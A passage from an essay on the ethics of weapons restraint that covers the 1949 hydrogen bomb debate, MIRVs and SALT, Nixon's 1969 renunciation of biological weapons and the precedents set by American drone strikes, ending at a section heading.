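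They gave no reason to expect the Soviet government to follow the example. They even argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, which makes it harder to see why American restraint would have had more influence. Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, discussed this with Oppenheimer and Conant and could not understand why they expected restraint to influence the Soviet government.

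Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex. They used stronger language than the majority, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more conditional. They wanted the President to declare it wrong to begin developing the Super and to invite other nations to pledge not to build one either. The pledge would need no inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test from a distance, as the United States had just done with the Soviet atomic bomb. If someone cheated, America would still have its atomic bombs.

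*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that Fermi reluctantly concluded that the United States would have to develop the Super if the Soviets did, whereas Oppenheimer and Conant opposed it even in that case. None of the three had been consistent. Oppenheimer and Fermi had endorsed the Super during the war and opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and Fermi again urged work on it from 1947 until the month of the report. These changes of mind suggest that people who took the moral question seriously found it hard, though they don't refute the arguments the three men made.

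Both annexes meet the demand of the present-duty view, because they treat the danger to future people as a reason that could change the decision to develop the bomb. The majority objected mainly to the slaughter of civilians, and much of its case would stand even if no rival could ever copy the bomb. Fermi and Rabi shared that objection but also offered a way to stop the weapon from spreading before anyone had it.

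### The case for building it

Teller had already made the opposing argument, a nearly pure form of the deferral view, in an October 1945 letter to Fermi that Galison and Bernstein quote. He wrote that if the bomb was possible, Americans could only delay it by some years, and that international control might be more stable once people knew "the full extent of the problem".

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission split three to two in its memorandum to Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Lilienthal, now the chairman, and two colleagues recommended against developing the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean replied that publicly renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, might shake Western Europe's confidence and would have no good effect in Moscow. Yet he and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about controls first, and to develop the bomb only if the approach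 failed or no early opportunity for it arose.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one would be "intolerable", and that American restraint would not prevent the Soviets from building theirs. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, reached the same conclusion unhappily. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, quotes him as saying, "I do not think we should intentionally lose the armaments race."

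On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers on the hydrogen bomb for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build one, was told they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. Four days earlier, Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying. His confession came too late to affect the January decision, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) it influenced Truman's order six weeks later for an all-out programme.

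McGeorge Bundy, former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reviewed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman was right to build the bomb rather than renounce it unilaterally, but should have had a third option, a mutual ban on thermonuclear tests. Fermi and Rabi had supplied its main elements, but nobody asked them to elaborate. Acheson's staff never studied it, and officials kept the debate so secret that outsiders had little chance to suggest it.

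Bundy overstates the case when he writes that no one presented such alternatives to the President. In its memorandum, the Commission told Truman that two advisers wanted to make American restraint conditional on a Soviet pledge. It also described the secret approach that Dean and Strauss preferred, and said that the United States could probably detect the first Soviet test. Truman had the elements of an alternative by November, although nobody had combined them into a plan.

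The tests that followed were closer together than either side's critics would have liked:

| Date | Country | What it tested | Explosive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first true hydrogen bomb design, far too heavy to use as a weapon | 10 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | An intermediate bomb that drew part of its power from fusion | About 0.4 megatons |
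| 1 March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a design that aircraft could deliver | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | Its first true hydrogen bomb | More than 1 megaton |

The United States and the Soviet Union tested comparable hydrogen bomb designs three years apart. People who believe that Truman acted just in time often cite a shorter gap, the less than ten months between the first American test and the Soviet test of 1953. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) rejects that comparison because the 1953 Soviet bomb was a large boosted atomic bomb.

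### What a delay would have cost the United States

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York (1975), the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, worked out what might have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and tested their intermediate bomb in August 1953, as they actually did. By then the United States would have had the half-megaton, purely atomic bomb that it tested in November 1952. The Soviet test would have ended American restraint, but it would not have put the Soviet Union ahead.

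The Mike test came almost three years after Truman's decision. A programme of similar speed that started in August 1953 would have produced a comparable test in about April 1956. York thought it would probably have been faster, because computers had improved and theoretical work and boosting experiments would have continued. He put the likely date between September 1955 and April 1956.

In what he called the worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested their true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, and the two countries would have reached it within months of each other. Neither could have built a large stock of them in that time. A brief Soviet lead in one type of weapon would hardly have left the Americans defenceless, since the United States had about 3,000 nuclear weapons in 1955 and the Soviet Union about 200.

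York thought that without an American test, the Soviet test would more likely have come much later, in 1957 or 1958. Mike had shown Soviet scientists that a better design than their own existed, and its radioactive fallout might have helped them work out that design.

Soviet evidence gives some support to the first half of that claim. After Mike, Beria told Kurchatov that the Americans had apparently tested something similar to the intermediate Soviet bomb, and ordered every effort to finish the Soviet one. The American test therefore spurred the Soviet programme, although Beria misunderstood what the Americans had built. The Soviets seem to have learned little from the fallout. Altshuler (2009), in *Andrei Sakharov as a physicist in all facets of his life*, writes that Soviet leaders knew how powerful the American tests were but did not know the new principle behind them. In early 1954 the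 responsible minister, Vyacheslav Malyshev, opposed his scientists' proposal to switch to that principle, which he would hardly have done if spies or fallout had revealed it.

York's reconstruction makes a good case that the United States could have held back at an acceptable risk. It can't show that restraint would have worked, and York didn't claim that it would. It also depends on American scientists making the crucial discovery as early as they did. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the working design in 1951, while others were finishing calculations for a test that the United States had added in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. Without that work, the idea might have taken longer.

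Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought that any president would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviets had appeared to get ahead after the United States had held back. He may have been right, but that damage would have fallen on a president and his party, and it seems a weak excuse for not making an offer that the country could have made without serious risk.

### Whether Stalin would have held back

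Andrei Sakharov, who designed much of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, doubted that American restraint would have achieved anything. In his 1990 memoirs, he wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing could have dissuaded them from developing it. He thought they would have taken an American decision to stop as a trick or a sign of weakness, and pressed on in either case.

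The timing of the Soviet work supports him. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the physicist Igor Tamm received orders to help study a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, and Sakharov joined his group. This was more than a year before the American committee met. Soviet officials had heard of the idea even earlier, because a British newspaper reported in October 1945 that a bomb a hundred times more powerful than those dropped on Japan was possible.

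Sakharov's testimony seriously weakens the majority's hope that an American example would influence Moscow. But he was a 28-year-old physicist in October 1949 and had no part in Stalin's decisions, so his account of Stalin's probable reaction is only an informed judgment. It is also weaker evidence of how Stalin would have reacted to a pledge that other countries could check. Stalin might have thought an unconditional American promise foolish and still seen some value in a deal that kept the United States from testing. Nobody offered him such a deal, so the archives can't contain his response.

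Stalin died in March 1953, before his scientists had found the design for a true hydrogen bomb. His successor as premier, Georgy Malenkov, said in March 1954 that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation (Holloway, *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*). York thought American restraint might have delayed the bomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and that both were more interested in limiting weapons than Truman and Stalin had been. He thought restraint had much less than an even chance of leading to an agreement, but that the possible benefit was worth a small risk.

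Sakharov may be right that Stalin would have gone ahead, and York may also be right that the United States could have waited to find out. If both are right, a conditional offer in 1950 was a low-risk gamble with a poor chance of success. The majority's unconditional promise would have been a worse gamble, because the Soviet Union would have lost nothing by continuing.

### How one missile came to carry several warheads

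The hydrogen bomb soon became small enough for a missile to carry several. At first the warheads scattered around one target. In the 1960s American engineers added a small manoeuvring stage, often called a bus, which released each warhead on a slightly different course so that it could hit a separate target. Engineers had learned some of the techniques from rockets that put several satellites into orbit. Warheads released this way are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs.

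MIRVs change the arithmetic of a nuclear attack. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be confident of destroying it:

| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker uses | Silos it can destroy | Missiles it has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 67 | 100 | 33 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

With one warhead per missile, attacking is foolish, because the attacker uses up its whole force and the victim still has 50 missiles. With ten, the attacker can destroy every silo and keep most of its force. Each side then has a reason to fire early in a crisis, if only because it fears losing its own missiles. The real reward was smaller than in this invented example, because both superpowers also had submarines at sea that were hard to find, and many of the early American warheads were too weak or inaccurate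 to destroy a hardened silo. But accuracy was improving, and planners could foresee that the problem would grow.

### From the first flights to SALT

The United States flew its first two MIRVed missiles, the Air Force's Minuteman III and the Navy's Poseidon, on 16 August 1968. Washington and Moscow were about to announce arms talks when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August, and the Johnson administration cancelled the announcement. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) did not open until November 1969.

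Some senators and officials wanted Nixon to suspend MIRV flight tests before American engineers finished them. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling on both countries to suspend further deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons, including MIRVs. That month the American delegation proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but with on-site inspection, which the Soviet government had always refused. The Soviets proposed a ban on production and deployment that would have left them free to test. Each proposal protected the position of the government that made it, because the United States had already tested MIRVs and could stop, while the Soviet Union had not and needed to catch up.

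Minuteman III entered service in mid-1970 with three warheads, and Poseidon the following year with about ten. The agreements that Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed in May 1972 limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers for five years, but set no limit on warheads per missile. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them about two years later. Its missiles were larger and could carry more weight than American ones, so MIRVs eventually let it threaten American silos with a large force. By the late 1970s American officials were worried about an attack on the silos, which MIRVs, an American innovation, had made attractive.

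### The defence of the decision

Soviet missile defences gave the Pentagon its best reason to develop MIRVs. The Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and some American analysts suspected that another defensive network could also shoot down missiles. An attacker can overwhelm interceptors by sending more warheads, and putting several on each missile costs less than building more missiles. If a large Soviet defence had made American retaliation doubtful, MIRVs would have made it credible again.

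This argument was sound in the mid-1960s but became much weaker when the 1972 treaty limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors apiece. The argument's defenders could still say that the Soviets might break the treaty, or that American warheads compensated for the larger number of launchers that the 1972 freeze allowed the Soviet Union. The second reason is odd coming from the side with the more advanced weapon, since a ban on MIRVs would also have kept the Soviets from putting many warheads on those extra launchers.

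Verification was difficult because satellites could photograph a silo but couldn't count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Radars and ships could track test flights, however, and an untested MIRV would be too unreliable to depend on. A ban on tests was therefore easier to verify than a ban on deployment, provided it came before the tests had succeeded.

American officials also had reason to doubt that Moscow would agree. In 1968 the Soviet Union began testing its large SS-9 missile with three warheads, and some Pentagon officials suspected that the missile could aim each one at a separate silo, though intelligence analysts disagreed. Soviet negotiators showed little interest in stopping while they were behind. That does not excuse the United States for attaching inspection terms they were almost certain to reject. If it had suspended its own tests in early 1969 for a fixed period,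 on condition that the Soviets flew no multiple warheads, it would have tested Soviet intentions more fairly while giving up little.

### When the chance to agree ran out

Putting off the original bargain on the hydrogen bomb until after the Mike test made it impossible. Before the test, neither government had proved that a design worked, and each could have detected the other's attempt to do so. Afterwards the United States could build bombs to a proven design without further explosions, so a test ban could no longer prevent the weapon from existing. Bundy said of the proposal that "it was then or never". The superpowers banned atmospheric tests in 1963, but by then both had hydrogen bombs in their arsenals.

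Institutional interests had begun to block the bargain even before the first hydrogen bomb test. Early in 1952 Vannevar Bush urged Acheson to seek an agreement before the test, but laboratories and politicians had already committed themselves to the test, and Acheson would not try to change the plan.

Waiting made an agreement on MIRVs much harder to reach, but not impossible. As with the hydrogen bomb, once the weapon had been tested, negotiators could no longer stop it at the stage that was easiest to monitor. Deployment then gave the Air Force and the Navy a weapon each wanted to keep. Because negotiators could not verify which missiles carried MIRVs, the SALT II treaty of 1979 counted every missile of a type tested with them as carrying them. It capped the number of these missiles instead of abolishing them. In 1993 the American and Russian presidents signed a treaty to remove MIRVs from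 land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

Waiting did help in some ways, since spy satellites improved and leaders changed. But a government gets those benefits from delaying talks only if the weapon does not advance in the meantime. Henry Smyth, one of the three commissioners who opposed the Super, made a related point when he wrote to Truman that a decision to refrain would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed.

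When an agreement depends on detecting tests, the timing condition therefore needs a different deadline. Talks and any preparations for verification must finish before the leader's own decisive test, even if its rival is still years behind. Truman had 33 months between his January decision and the Mike test, which was enough time for two years of talks, and equipment for detecting tests was already in use. The MIRV talks opened fifteen months after the first American flight tests, so they would have met the deadline only if Washington had stopped testing while it negotiated.

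## Declining to make mass killing cheap: biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969, eight days after the SALT talks opened, Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for any other government to agree. These weapons use living organisms, such as anthrax bacteria, to kill or sicken people, animals or crops, and the United States had been developing them since the Second World War. Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard, had been urging officials to stop for much of the 1960s. He argued, mainly from American self-interest, that the country should not develop such weapons because of who else would end up with them.

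### Why the strongest state should not want a cheap weapon

Meselson began working on biological weapons in 1963 as a summer consultant to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave in his nineties, he described a visit to Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland. An officer showed him a building where the Army made anthrax spores and explained that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought the low price was the best reason to stop making them. He said the United States should want strategic weapons to be "so expensive that nobody could afford them but us".

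He gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a fuller version on 30 April 1969. The argument in Meselson's *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, the edited text of his testimony, runs roughly as follows:

1. A state with nuclear weapons gains almost nothing by adding biological ones.
2. A state or armed group without nuclear weapons could gain a great deal from them.
3. A leading state that develops them encourages others to do the same and weakens the custom against using them.
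4. The leading state therefore loses more than it gains.

Anthrax takes days to make people ill and does not damage missiles, so the United States could still have fired every nuclear missile it had after a Soviet anthrax attack on its cities. Meselson told the senators that such an attack on a nuclear power would be "absolutely lunatic". The committee's chairman, William Fulbright, asked whether biological weapons might still strengthen deterrence. Meselson replied that nuclear weapons were reliable and already deterred attack, whereas nobody could say whether an anthrax bomb would work. The low weight of a biological warhead also gave little advantage, because the missile carrying it weighed far more than any warhead.

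Senator Clifford Case suggested that germs might give a country without nuclear weapons some means of retaliation, and Meselson agreed. If such weapons worked as their designers hoped, one aircraft could attack many thousands of square miles. Meselson also thought guerrillas would gain more than governments from light mortar shells filled with nerve gas, since guerrillas usually know where government troops are and the troops seldom know where the guerrillas are.

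The strongest state has the most to lose when a cheap weapon spreads. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has a military strength of 100, a poor state has 5, and the weapon adds 20 to any state that holds it. The strong state starts out twenty times as powerful as the poor one. Once both have the weapon, their strengths are 120 and 25, so the strong state is less than five times as powerful.

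He had long argued that American work would encourage others. In 1966 The Harvard Crimson reported his view that American policy could only stimulate other countries to develop chemical and biological weapons. In 1969 he told the senators that such decisions were likely to affect "the military environment we face years after those decisions are made". He wanted a policy that was "proof against whatever other countries are doing", and thought a promise never to be the first to use these weapons came close.

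Meselson could consistently argue that biological weapons were too unreliable for the United States and still dangerous in other hands. A nuclear power already has something better, while a weaker state or a terrorist group may settle for a weapon that works only sometimes. American research was also reducing the uncertainty about the weapons' effects. In the Statecraft interview, Meselson said the Army had infected hundreds of volunteers with tularaemia, a treatable bacterial disease, and had learned accurately how large a dose was needed. A country that could never have run such trials would have benefited from the results.

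Meselson thought that even public warnings about these weapons could do harm by giving someone the idea, and a 1999 al-Qaeda memo supports him. In it, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

### How Nixon reached his decision

Nixon's Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons on the same day that Meselson testified, so the testimony probably did not prompt the request. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) reports that Laird expected growing criticism of the programmes. The Vietnam War had increased public hostility to them, and in 1968 nerve agent from an Army test in Utah had apparently killed about 6,000 sheep. There was also diplomatic pressure to settle the policy. The U.S. State Department's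 *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* reports that the American representative at the United Nations warned Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that an unsettled policy would put his delegation in considerable difficulty.

The review began in May and ended with a report on 10 November. The question was whether the United States should keep lethal biological weapons, keep ones meant only to incapacitate, or confine itself to research. The President's scientific advisers had already recommended ending all offensive work and destroying the stocks. Laird favoured research for defence and to guard against technological surprise, and State Department officials advised their Secretary to support him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, wanted to keep an offensive option. Meselson later said that the chiefs disliked giving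 up anything for fear of setting a precedent.

Nixon said in his 1969 announcement that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics and harm future generations (reprinted in Meselson, Bunn and colleagues, *Symposium on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, 1970). He renounced all methods of biological warfare and limited research to defence. He kept lethal chemical weapons but promised not to use them first. The formal order, Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, also associated the United States with a British draft treaty against biological weapons.

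These public reasons do not include the danger of giving poorer countries a cheap weapon. Nixon also cared about publicity. According to Wampler, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved this because he lacked the confidence of the public and of foreign leaders. Meselson had some influence, since he knew Kissinger well from Harvard and sent him papers on the risks and limited usefulness of these weapons. But the Secretary of Defense and the President's own scientists also supported the change, and nobody can show that the argument about cheap weapons decided it.

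His influence is easier to trace in the decision on toxins, poisons that living things produce but chemists can sometimes make. The American stock included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. Officials disagreed about whether the November announcement covered toxins. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them however they were made, Laird wanted to keep only those that chemists could synthesise, and the State Department wanted to renounce them all. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins completely.

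Meselson said Kissinger told him that the only section of Meselson's paper that had mattered to Nixon was about the President's authority and credibility. It quoted a question from a newspaper editorial about how a president could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism, though Nixon had renounced only the first use of nerve gas. If Meselson remembered this correctly, his argument about cheap weapons contributed little to his most successful intervention.

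### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union had wanted a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it accepted a separate biological one. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons and toxins, but allows work for protective or other peaceful purposes. It provided for no inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

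Meselson and colleagues had expected safeguards to be an obstacle. Negotiators left them out, which made agreement possible less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement. Governments negotiated in the 1990s to add inspections, but the effort failed when the United States rejected the draft in 2001, citing doubts that inspectors could detect cheating and fears for its defensive research and for business secrets. Meselson blamed the drug industry's trade association, which opposed factory visits, though he recalled the head of Merck, a large drug company, telling him he would welcome them.

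In the Statecraft interview, Meselson defended unverifiable treaties with an argument he credited to a former Soviet negotiator. When a committee considers a secret weapons programme, its member from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other countries find out. A treaty strengthens that person's case, because discovery would expose the head of state as a liar. The theory is plausible, but the Soviet government pursued a secret programme despite the treaty.

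### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In about 1973, soon after signing the convention, its leaders secretly began a major expansion, much of it through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. By the late 1980s the programme employed roughly 60,000 people at dozens of sites, according to common estimates. They worked on diseases including anthrax, smallpox and plague, and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The American stock that Nixon gave up had included a little over 200 pounds of anthrax. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that a single Soviet plant in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes within a year of an order to mobilise.

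The first strong sign came in April 1979, when a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson found that explanation plausible in the 1980s, but in 1994 a team he led showed that the spores had drifted through the air from the plant. By then Western governments had learned much more about the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad before defecting to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Alibek moved to the United States later that year.

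In 1949 the majority of the hydrogen bomb committee hoped that American restraint would set an example. The United States set such an example in 1969 by renouncing biological weapons, but the Soviet government did not follow it. This is strong evidence against relying on example to restrain a powerful rival.

It is less clear that American restraint encouraged the Soviet expansion. Soviet leaders may have valued a secret lead more once the United States had stopped. But in the early 1970s biologists were learning to transfer genes between organisms, and Soviet scientists told their leaders that this would make new weapons possible. The Soviet Union therefore had a reason to expand its program regardless of what the United States did.

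Many Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped. Wampler mentions several grounds for suspicion. Nixon's order still allowed offensive research where defence required it. In violation of his ban, the CIA kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, which a Senate investigation revealed in 1975. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has written that American intelligence even fed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. Alibek said he believed in an American programme until he toured the old sites in December 1991 and found nothing. If Soviet leaders also believed in one in 1973, they could hardly have seen the American renunciation as an opportunity.

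American restraint therefore probably had little effect on the Soviet decision. Greater openness might have helped, although the Soviets remained suspicious even after the American government converted its germ factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, into a civilian laboratory. Continuing the American programme would probably not have stopped the Soviet one either. It would have confirmed Soviet suspicions and given Soviet spies more to steal.

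The United States lost little military power by keeping its promise, since its nuclear weapons could still deter a Soviet attack. In that sense the policy could withstand Soviet cheating, as Meselson had wanted. But it could not protect anyone from an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk. It also could not stop the Soviet Union from creating much of what he feared, a large body of knowledge and many trained people whom poorer countries might one day hire.

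The convention may at least have limited what other countries learned from the Soviet programme, because a government that must hide a weapon can't parade it, sell it openly or boast about its tests. Even so, in 1989 the director of the CIA said that at least ten countries were working on biological weapons, and by early 1991 Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with germs and toxins. More countries might have pursued biological weapons if the United States had not renounced them, but no one can say how many.

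### When the argument applies to another weapon

Duty and self-interest both favored renouncing biological weapons in 1969, so Nixon's decision is weak evidence of whether governments will restrain themselves when restraint requires a sacrifice. The sacrifice seemed especially small because many officials doubted that the weapons were useful. Meselson recalled that Fort Detrick had trouble getting any of the armed services to want a biological weapon.

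*Biological warfare*, however, describes the American programme as having finally succeeded after 25 years when Nixon ended it. Hoffman (2010), in *nixon decision of 1969*, describes reports of 1960s field tests that suggested the weapons could spread infectious doses predictably over wide areas. The accuracy of those reports is disputed, and he could not establish whether Nixon had seen them.

Meselson's argument still holds if the weapon is useful, provided the leading state has another way to do the same job. If biological weapons worked well, the United States would have given up more by renouncing them, but it would also have had more reason to avoid proving that they worked.

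The argument applies to another weapon only if that weapon is also cheap enough for weaker actors to make once someone has shown them how. Biological weapons meet this condition less easily than Meselson's phrase "super cheap" suggests. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet when it sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain and killed nobody. The leading state's contribution matters more in such a case, because imitators lack tested methods and experienced staff.

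The leader's work must also make a real difference to when others get the weapon. Here the argument was stronger for poor countries than for the Soviet Union, which had its own scientists and had started early. The same conditions give different results for two earlier weapons:

| Weapon | Could the leader do without it? | Could weaker actors afford it? | Did the leader's work hasten its spread? |
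|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Yes, because it had nuclear weapons | Probably, with skilled staff | Probably little for the Soviet Union, perhaps more for poor countries |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Probably for several years | No | Perhaps by a few years |
| HMS *Dreadnought*, 1905 | Not once rivals built similar ships | Only those with large budgets | Little for the United States, more for Germany |

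The hydrogen bomb fails on cheapness, so its opponents had to rely on other arguments, and Britain had no substitute for all-big-gun ships.

Restraint also requires a rule that is easy to recognise. Meselson quoted the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that "no gas" was a simple rule, while limited uses of gas raised endless questions. "No biological weapons" is nearly as simple, but defensive research makes it harder to apply, because scientists have to handle dangerous organisms to develop vaccines against them. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a scientist in the Army's own defensive programme had sent them. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

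The argument does not clearly show whether a leader should give up a cheap weapon for which it has no substitute. Giving it up to slow its spread would leave the leader without something it needs, while a rival could develop the weapon in secret. Meselson's policy was safe against cheating only because the United States could rely on its nuclear weapons.

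## After a weapon is in service: precedent, export and theft

Nixon gave up a weapon that the American armed services barely wanted. States usually keep a weapon that works, and once it is in service it is too late to ask whether they should have built it. They still decide how to use it, what right they claim to use it, whom to sell it to, and how well to guard it. Armed drones, which pilots fly by remote control, are a good test of what a state owes when it uses and sells a weapon. Only the United States, Britain and Israel had them before 2011, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020). Software that American intelligence used to break into computers, and then lost, is the clearest case of what a state owes in guarding a weapon.

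### Strikes outside war zones

The United States first fired on an enemy from a drone in Afghanistan in November 2001. A year later the CIA used one to kill a suspected terrorist in Yemen, where the United States was not at war. *Drone Warfare in Counterterrorism and Normative Change* (Birdsall, 2018) cites a count of 424 American drone attacks in Pakistan between 2004 and 2016, 373 of them under President Obama.

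On 30 April 2012 John Brennan, Obama's chief counterterrorism adviser, publicly defended these killings in *The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy* (Brennan, 2012). He argued that they were lawful because the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and was also defending itself. He said it could strike in another country if that country consented or was "unable or unwilling to take action against the threat". He acknowledged that many more countries would get drones, that some of them would care less about innocent lives, and that the United States was "establishing precedents that other nations may follow". He said the President required the highest possible standards because "we cannot expect of others what we will not do ourselves".

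Few officials have endorsed the present-duty view as plainly as Brennan did, at least for decisions about use. But Human Rights Watch (2012) objected that he presented important limits as matters of choice. For instance, he suggested that the law required a threat to be imminent only when the target was an American citizen. Other governments could copy that discretion as easily as the limits. A writer for Lawfare, an American website on national security law, thought instead that Brennan's stated rules would help restrain other countries.

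The vagueness may have been partly deliberate. *Clarifying the Rules for Targeted Killing*, a RAND Corporation study by Davis, McNerney and Greenberg, found American officials willing to let international norms arise from what countries did, including the United States. The three suggest that the government feared strict rules for drones would be hard to confine to drones, but they did not think this a good reason. Birdsall argues that the Obama administration was trying to change what self-defence and armed conflict meant in international law, whereas Bush's officials had mostly claimed emergency exemptions. If she is right, Obama's more lawyerly approach set the larger precedent, because other states can use a general rule more easily than an emergency exception.

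### A proposal for accountability

In *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime* (2015), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane accepted that drones are intrinsically no worse than bombs or commandos. But drones are cheap, precise and easy to conceal, and they put no pilot at risk. Buchanan and Keohane worried that these advantages may tempt governments to use force too often and to violate other countries' sovereignty, and that they make it harder to find out when someone has unlawfully killed civilians.

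Buchanan and Keohane thought a treaty was out of reach for the foreseeable future, so they proposed an informal arrangement that included both states and private organisations. Governments would disclose what they did, and an ombudsperson with broad powers would investigate strikes and publish the findings so that citizens could hold their governments to account. The proposal is a useful answer to the deferral view because it gives a first holder something to do before anyone is ready to negotiate.

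It also depends on governments disclosing operations they prefer to hide. The CIA neither confirmed nor denied individual strikes. When the Obama administration published totals in 2016, it said that strikes outside war zones had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. *Who's Next To Borrow from America's Drone Strike "Playbook"?* (Boghani, 2016) gives the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figure as 380. An ombudsperson could have examined the difference, but only with access to the government's evidence. In 2019 President Trump revoked the requirement to publish such totals each year. No government has set up the wider arrangement.

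### Did later users copy the American claim?

A sceptic can reply that rival governments kill people abroad when it suits them and cite American practice only as an excuse. *The Proliferation of Drone Warfare*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, attributes a similar view to the military historian Max Boot, who thought other countries were unlikely to follow an American precedent. The article answers that powerful states do shape norms, as the United States did when it spread ideas about human rights after 1945. That comparison is weaker than it seems because the United States backed those ideas with treaties, aid and military occupation.

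A state can acquire armed drones without claiming a right to use them across borders. Nigeria and Burkina Faso, for example, have mostly used theirs against insurgents at home, which requires no theory about foreign territory. States can also kill abroad without drones, as Russia did in 2004 when its agents killed a Chechen separatist leader in Qatar with a car bomb. According to *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022), by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK, 11 of the 22 states known to operate large armed drones had used them for cross-border strikes by May 2022. That figure shows that the practice has spread, but not where the later users got their reasons for it.

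Britain is the best example of a state that adopted both. In August 2015 a British drone killed a British member of the Islamic State in Syria, where Britain was not then at war. Prime Minister David Cameron cited an "inherent right to self-protection". Boghani describes this as following the American example, although Britain did not accept that it was in a global war with the group. A parliamentary committee asked the government to explain what it meant by an "imminent" threat, which was also one of the doubtful points in Brennan's speech.

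Turkey's case is more mixed. In July 2015 it told the United Nations Security Council that Syria was neither able nor willing to deal with the Islamic State, much as the United States had said ten months earlier. Turkey was still using piloted jets and had no armed drones of its own in service. But its forces had been pursuing Kurdish militants into Iraq since the 1980s, so the American argument gave it a better justification for a long-standing practice. In January 2024 Iran and Pakistan used missiles and drones to attack what each called terrorists on the other's soil. Their justifications resembled the American one, but there is little sign that it prompted the attacks.

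Israel's practice also had some influence on the United States. Israel was killing Palestinian militants from helicopters before the United States had used an armed drone, and in July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel called such killings extrajudicial. Within about a year and a half, the United States was doing much the same in Yemen.

China provides one case of restraint. It said it had considered sending a drone to kill a drug trafficker hiding in Myanmar, and later denied it, according to Brookings' *Why Drones Work*. Chinese police eventually took custody of him with help from Laos, and a Chinese court tried him.

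The United States itself may have stretched the American claim furthest. In January 2020 it used a drone to kill Qasem Soleimani, an Iranian general and so an official of another state. Since September 2025 it has attacked boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that it says carry drugs, and it has told Congress that it is in an armed conflict with the cartels. Obama had said he worried about what a later president could do with drones. A government that considers precedent should think about not only its rivals but also its own successors, who inherit the weapon, the legal opinions and the staff who are used to both.

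Even if rivals want the precedent only as cover, it has some value to them. A government that expects protests or sanctions after a killing abroad may hesitate, but it has less reason to if the governments likely to protest also carry out such killings. Brookings, in defending the strikes, argues that vague American rules weaken a president's ability to denounce other countries. The precedent probably caused few additional killings by other countries, but it made some of the killings they carried out easier to defend.

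### American restraint and the sellers who replaced it

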